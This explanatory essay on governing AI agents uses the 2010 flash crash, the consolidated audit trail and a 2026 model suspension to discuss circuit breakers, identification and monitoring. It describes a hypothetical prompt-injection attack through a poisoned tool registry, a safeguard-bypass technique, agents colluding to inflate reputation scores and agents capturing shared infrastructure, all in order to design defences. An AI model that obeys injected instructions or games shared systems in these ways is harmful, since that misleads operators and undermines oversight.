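To apply a limit per owner, the website needs a trustworthy link from each agent to its principal and a combined count of what that principal's agents have done. It also has to choose the right principal. A travel company that buys tickets for 50,000 customers would reach its limit at once if the website counted the company as the buyer. If the delegation chain identifies the customers, the website can count each customer separately.

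The reseller could still buy four tickets from each of 500 websites. Preventing this requires counting the reseller's purchases across all of them. A payment company could count purchases made with its cards, but nobody is in a similar position to count messages, posts or requests for information. Anyone who kept a count across services would also learn which services each owner's agents used.

Limits on each owner do little when many owners' agents act the same way at once. If 100,000 people each send one agent to sell the same stock, every owner stays within the limit. The chain of sales in the earlier model needed only one sale from each agent. Stopping it would require limiting everyone to smaller orders or pausing trading, and stock markets have long experience with pauses.

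### The crash of 6 May 2010

At 2:42 p.m. on 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, was down 3.9 per cent for the day. Five minutes later it was down 9.16 per cent, and it then recovered almost all of that sudden fall in about a minute and a half. One share that had opened above $40 sold for a penny. This account comes from *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* (Schapiro, 2010), given by the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator.

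US exchanges already had a circuit breaker that could halt the whole market, but the fall was too small to trigger it. A narrower one worked at CME, a Chicago exchange operator that ran the market in E-mini futures, which are contracts on the future value of a broad share index. According to Duffy (2010), who testified to the Senate for CME, the price of these contracts fell 12.75 points in about half a second. CME's software then paused trading in them for five seconds, at 2:45:28 New York time.

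Slides that the SEC (2010) prepared for a meeting with the futures regulator state that the rebound began with this pause, which did not require anyone to identify a trader first. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarises the official findings, which centre on one fund manager's automated program. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and kept selling until 2:51 while prices rose. One event can't prove that the pause caused the recovery, since buyers might have returned anyway, but the recovery did not depend on stopping that seller.

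The pause applied only to the futures market, and the Dow continued to fall until 2:47. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in many falling shares, while other exchanges kept trading at full speed. Schapiro reported disagreement over whether the slower trading had attracted buyers or merely sent orders elsewhere. That evening the exchanges agreed on a common rule for cancelling trades at absurd prices, and cancelled trades in 286 securities.

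#### How long the explanation took

Investigators had to sift through more than 17 million trades from a single hour, and they took nearly five months to explain about 20 minutes of trading. *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, a page published by the CFTC, the futures regulator, dates the preliminary findings to 18 May and the full findings to 30 September.

Part of the difficulty was that no single record covered all the exchanges. The SEC wrote in *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012) that regulators had to "cobble together disparate data" from incomplete, inaccurate or slow systems. On 26 May 2010, less than three weeks after the crash, the SEC had proposed a consolidated audit trail that would follow every order for US-listed shares and options across all markets, from the moment a customer placed it until it was executed or cancelled.

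Building it took 14 years. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) gives the main dates and costs. The SEC adopted the rule in 2012 and approved a detailed plan in 2016, and the exchanges reported that the system was complete in July 2024. The SEC had expected it to cost about $55.8 million a year, but the exchanges first budgeted more than $248 million for 2025, partly because of the volume of data. The plan allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year, and the system received 154 trillion in 2024. After savings, the 2026 budget is about $156 million.

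The system's legal position is still changing. In July 2025, a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's method of dividing the cost but left the audit trail in place, according to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). The SEC approved a new funding method in March 2026. On 20 November, the SEC (2026) proposed to repeal the 2012 rule, take direct control of the system and pay for it with money from Congress. The public will have 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register. Firms must keep reporting in the meantime (National Law Review, *Letting the CAT in*).

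The audit trail also no longer collects customers' names, addresses or dates of birth, because of concerns about privacy and hacking. A regulator who needs a name has to use other sources, including an older system for requesting records from brokers. A logging system can therefore keep a detailed record of what happened separate from the record of who was behind it.

#### What the halts did instead

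The audit trail helps regulators explain events and punish misconduct. CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool* reports that the SEC has cited the audit trail's data in a case about an alleged $47 million front-running scheme, in which someone trades ahead of another investor's order. But firms have until 8 a.m. on the next trading day to report, so regulators cannot use the audit trail to interrupt a 20-minute crash.

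Trading halts can, and they arrived much sooner. Four days after the crash, Schapiro met the heads of six exchanges, who agreed on a framework for stronger circuit breakers. In June 2010 the exchanges began to pause trading in individual shares whose price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. WatersTechnology's *Flash Flood* reported that trading firms also supported a system called "limit up, limit down". This system replaced those pauses from 2013 and prevents trades outside a price band that moves with the market.

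These halts need up-to-date prices but not traders' names, so the intermediate position is too strong for circuit breakers. Identity matters instead when investors gain access to an exchange, which they do through brokers that regulators supervise. A regulator can also call the exchanges to a meeting. A halt would be much less effective if sellers could move to hundreds of unsupervised markets.

### Halting agents across platforms

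AI agents already have something close to hundreds of unsupervised markets. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack on a popular tool in a public registry, such as a tool that supplies market data. The attacker alters the tool so that its answers also contain hidden instructions. Agents that use the tool obey the instructions or include them in summaries for other agents, and within hours the instructions are circulating in dozens of organisations that have no dealings with each other.

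The registry can withdraw the tool, but it cannot reach the agents that have already read the instructions. Identity providers could suspend those agents' credentials, and marketplaces could refuse their orders. If the attack had led agents to change other registries, their operators would have to restore earlier versions at about the same time. Reid and colleagues point out that each of these techniques exists somewhere, but nobody has combined them across platforms.

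They identify two institutional gaps. No organization has brought the operators together to agree on who can call a halt, and on what evidence. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it interrupted agents. If a registry stopped every agent for an hour over a false alarm, hotels might sue it for lost bookings. An operator that fears such claims may wait for more certainty, and in a fast cascade that delay could matter more than what the logs contain.

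Identifiers and logs could make a halt narrower. If a million agents are active and logs show that 20,000 called an altered tool, platforms can stop those 20,000 and any agents they passed messages to. Without logs, platforms have to stop every agent or none. Stopping every agent could be dangerous if, for example, a hospital relied on one to order medicines. Platforms could use identifiers to exempt such agents, but attackers would then have a good reason to steal those identifiers.

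A narrow halt also takes longer to prepare, because someone has to read the logs first. Platforms could first pause all agents that do not need an exemption, then quickly release those with no connection to the tool. The pause would have to be short enough for honest businesses to tolerate. Reid and colleagues warn that thresholds are hard to set even for a single agent.

### Mapping who influences whom

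Some dangers build up too slowly to trip a circuit breaker. Suppose 40 purchasing agents each handle 1 per cent of a city's wholesale food orders. None of them looks important, but if they all belong to one owner, that owner handles 40 per cent of the orders. The result could be much the same if they have different owners but all follow one pricing agent's recommendations.

Tomašev and colleagues propose looking for such concentrations by mapping which agents influence which, with agents as points and each message, payment or recommendation as a link. Analysts would then look for groups whose combined abilities or connections exceed those of any member. In a report that came out of the Singapore meeting on agent risks, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list the monitoring of groups of agents as a research priority, partly to detect and shut down coordinated cyberattacks.

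A marketplace can draw this map for its own agents because their dealings pass through its systems. In an open environment, participants deal with each other without a platform in between, so nobody can see enough to draw the map. Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations could volunteer their records or pool summaries of them, but these methods are at an early stage and no institution exists to run them.

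Identifiers would let analysts map more of the links between agents when only some organisations share their logs. Suppose half of all agents belong to organisations that share logs, and that agents deal with each other at random. Analysts would then have logs from both agents for a quarter of all links, and from at least one agent for three-quarters. They could map all three-quarters if each log contained the counterparty's identifier, but only the quarter logged from both sides if it didn't. The missing links would probably not be random, however, because a group with something to hide would not volunteer its logs.

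An agent can be central on the map without being dangerous. A reliable weather service, for example, would have links to a huge number of agents. A small group of agents that could do something dangerous together might have few links. Regulators can use the map to choose which groups to test or which owners to question. But the map would also be a detailed record of who deals with whom, so a government could use it to find the organisers of a protest.

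### The models that went dark in June 2026

The 18-day shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June 2026 shows how finer identification could change an intervention. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a few security partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes a 12 June order to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees.

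Americans lost access too, because Anthropic could not check nationality in real time. The controls ended on 30 June and general access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and MeriTalk. Some US organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 a few days earlier, after the government approved them.

In the early return of Mythos 5, identification let the government approve particular organisations without reopening the model to everyone, which shows on a small scale how precise such control can be.

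But a control can identify people precisely without targeting the danger precisely. The government was worried about a technique for getting round Fable 5's safeguards that a person of any nationality could have used. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the outcome, found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws without the technique. Before the controls ended, it trained a filter that works without information about the user's identity. The filter blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests.

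If only foreigners had lost access, there would also have been less pressure to settle the matter quickly, and the restriction might have lasted much longer. The government's letter gave no details of its security concern, so those affected had little to challenge. According to Biometric Update, technical experts cannot settle some questions, including what identity data companies may collect and how individuals can contest a restriction.

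Finer identification therefore makes intervention more precise but also easier to abuse, and the rules around an intervention largely determine which effect dominates. Stock exchanges publish the price movement that will trigger a trading halt, and the halt applies to every trader and ends automatically. An order to revoke an owner's agents has to target that owner, but a law could require the order to state a reason, expire on a fixed date and allow a quick appeal. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, and asks for a process set out in law that is transparent and based on technical facts. Measures that ignore identity, such as a general speed limit or a filter, might sometimes work equally well, and they give officials less opportunity to single anyone out.

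### If agents shape the registries

All these measures govern agents through registries, reputation scores and other shared systems. One objection is that agents may come to influence those systems. Reid and colleagues call this "substrate capture", in which some agents gain so much influence over their environment that they can entrench their own advantage.

An agent's lead in reputation can grow without fraud. Suppose two booking agents give identical service, but one has 60 good reviews and the other has 40. If four in five customers choose the agent with more reviews, and every customer leaves a good one, the totals after 900 more bookings will be 780 and 220. The leader's share of the reviews will have risen from 60 to 78 per cent, although its service was never better. Proof of who owns each agent would not prevent this, because every review is genuine.

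Agents that report on each other could distort the scores further. Reid and colleagues cite evidence that when language models combine reports about others, they give too much weight to praise and too little to criticism. A project at MIT is assembling a registry that would record agents' accuracy, punctuality and incidents across many operators. If the scores come from the agents' own reports, a group of agents could inflate them together, and no single operator would be responsible for the result.

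Agents also build some shared tools. The UK AI Security Institute found signs of AI authorship on 6 per cent of servers that offer tools to agents in early 2025, and on 62 per cent a year later. In the AI Village public experiment, agents have listed themselves in agent registries and written conventions for how others should contact them. None of this amounts to capture, since a person may have asked for the tool and checked it. Reid and colleagues describe agents taking over shared infrastructure as a theoretical concern that nobody has yet observed at scale.

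The objection is stronger for reputation systems than for identity registries. A reputation score has to use reports from those who dealt with an agent, many of whom will be agents themselves. An identity registry can rely on company records and human checks, and can be closed to edits by agents. It could still lose its independence if its staff approved whatever an AI assistant recommended, or if none of them understood the code that agents had written for it.

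Operators can weaken some of these feedback loops. If the booking site counted no more than 50 reviews for any agent, the second agent would catch up after about 50 more bookings. Reid and colleagues also suggest resetting scores or redistributing what the leading agents have accumulated. These corrections are easiest for things the registry records, such as reputation, and much harder for money, which capable agents might use to buy more computing power and become more capable still. Reid and colleagues argue that shared identity systems, circuit breakers and population-wide monitoring are easier to build while few agents operate in the open, and may be impossible to add once many agents depend on their absence.
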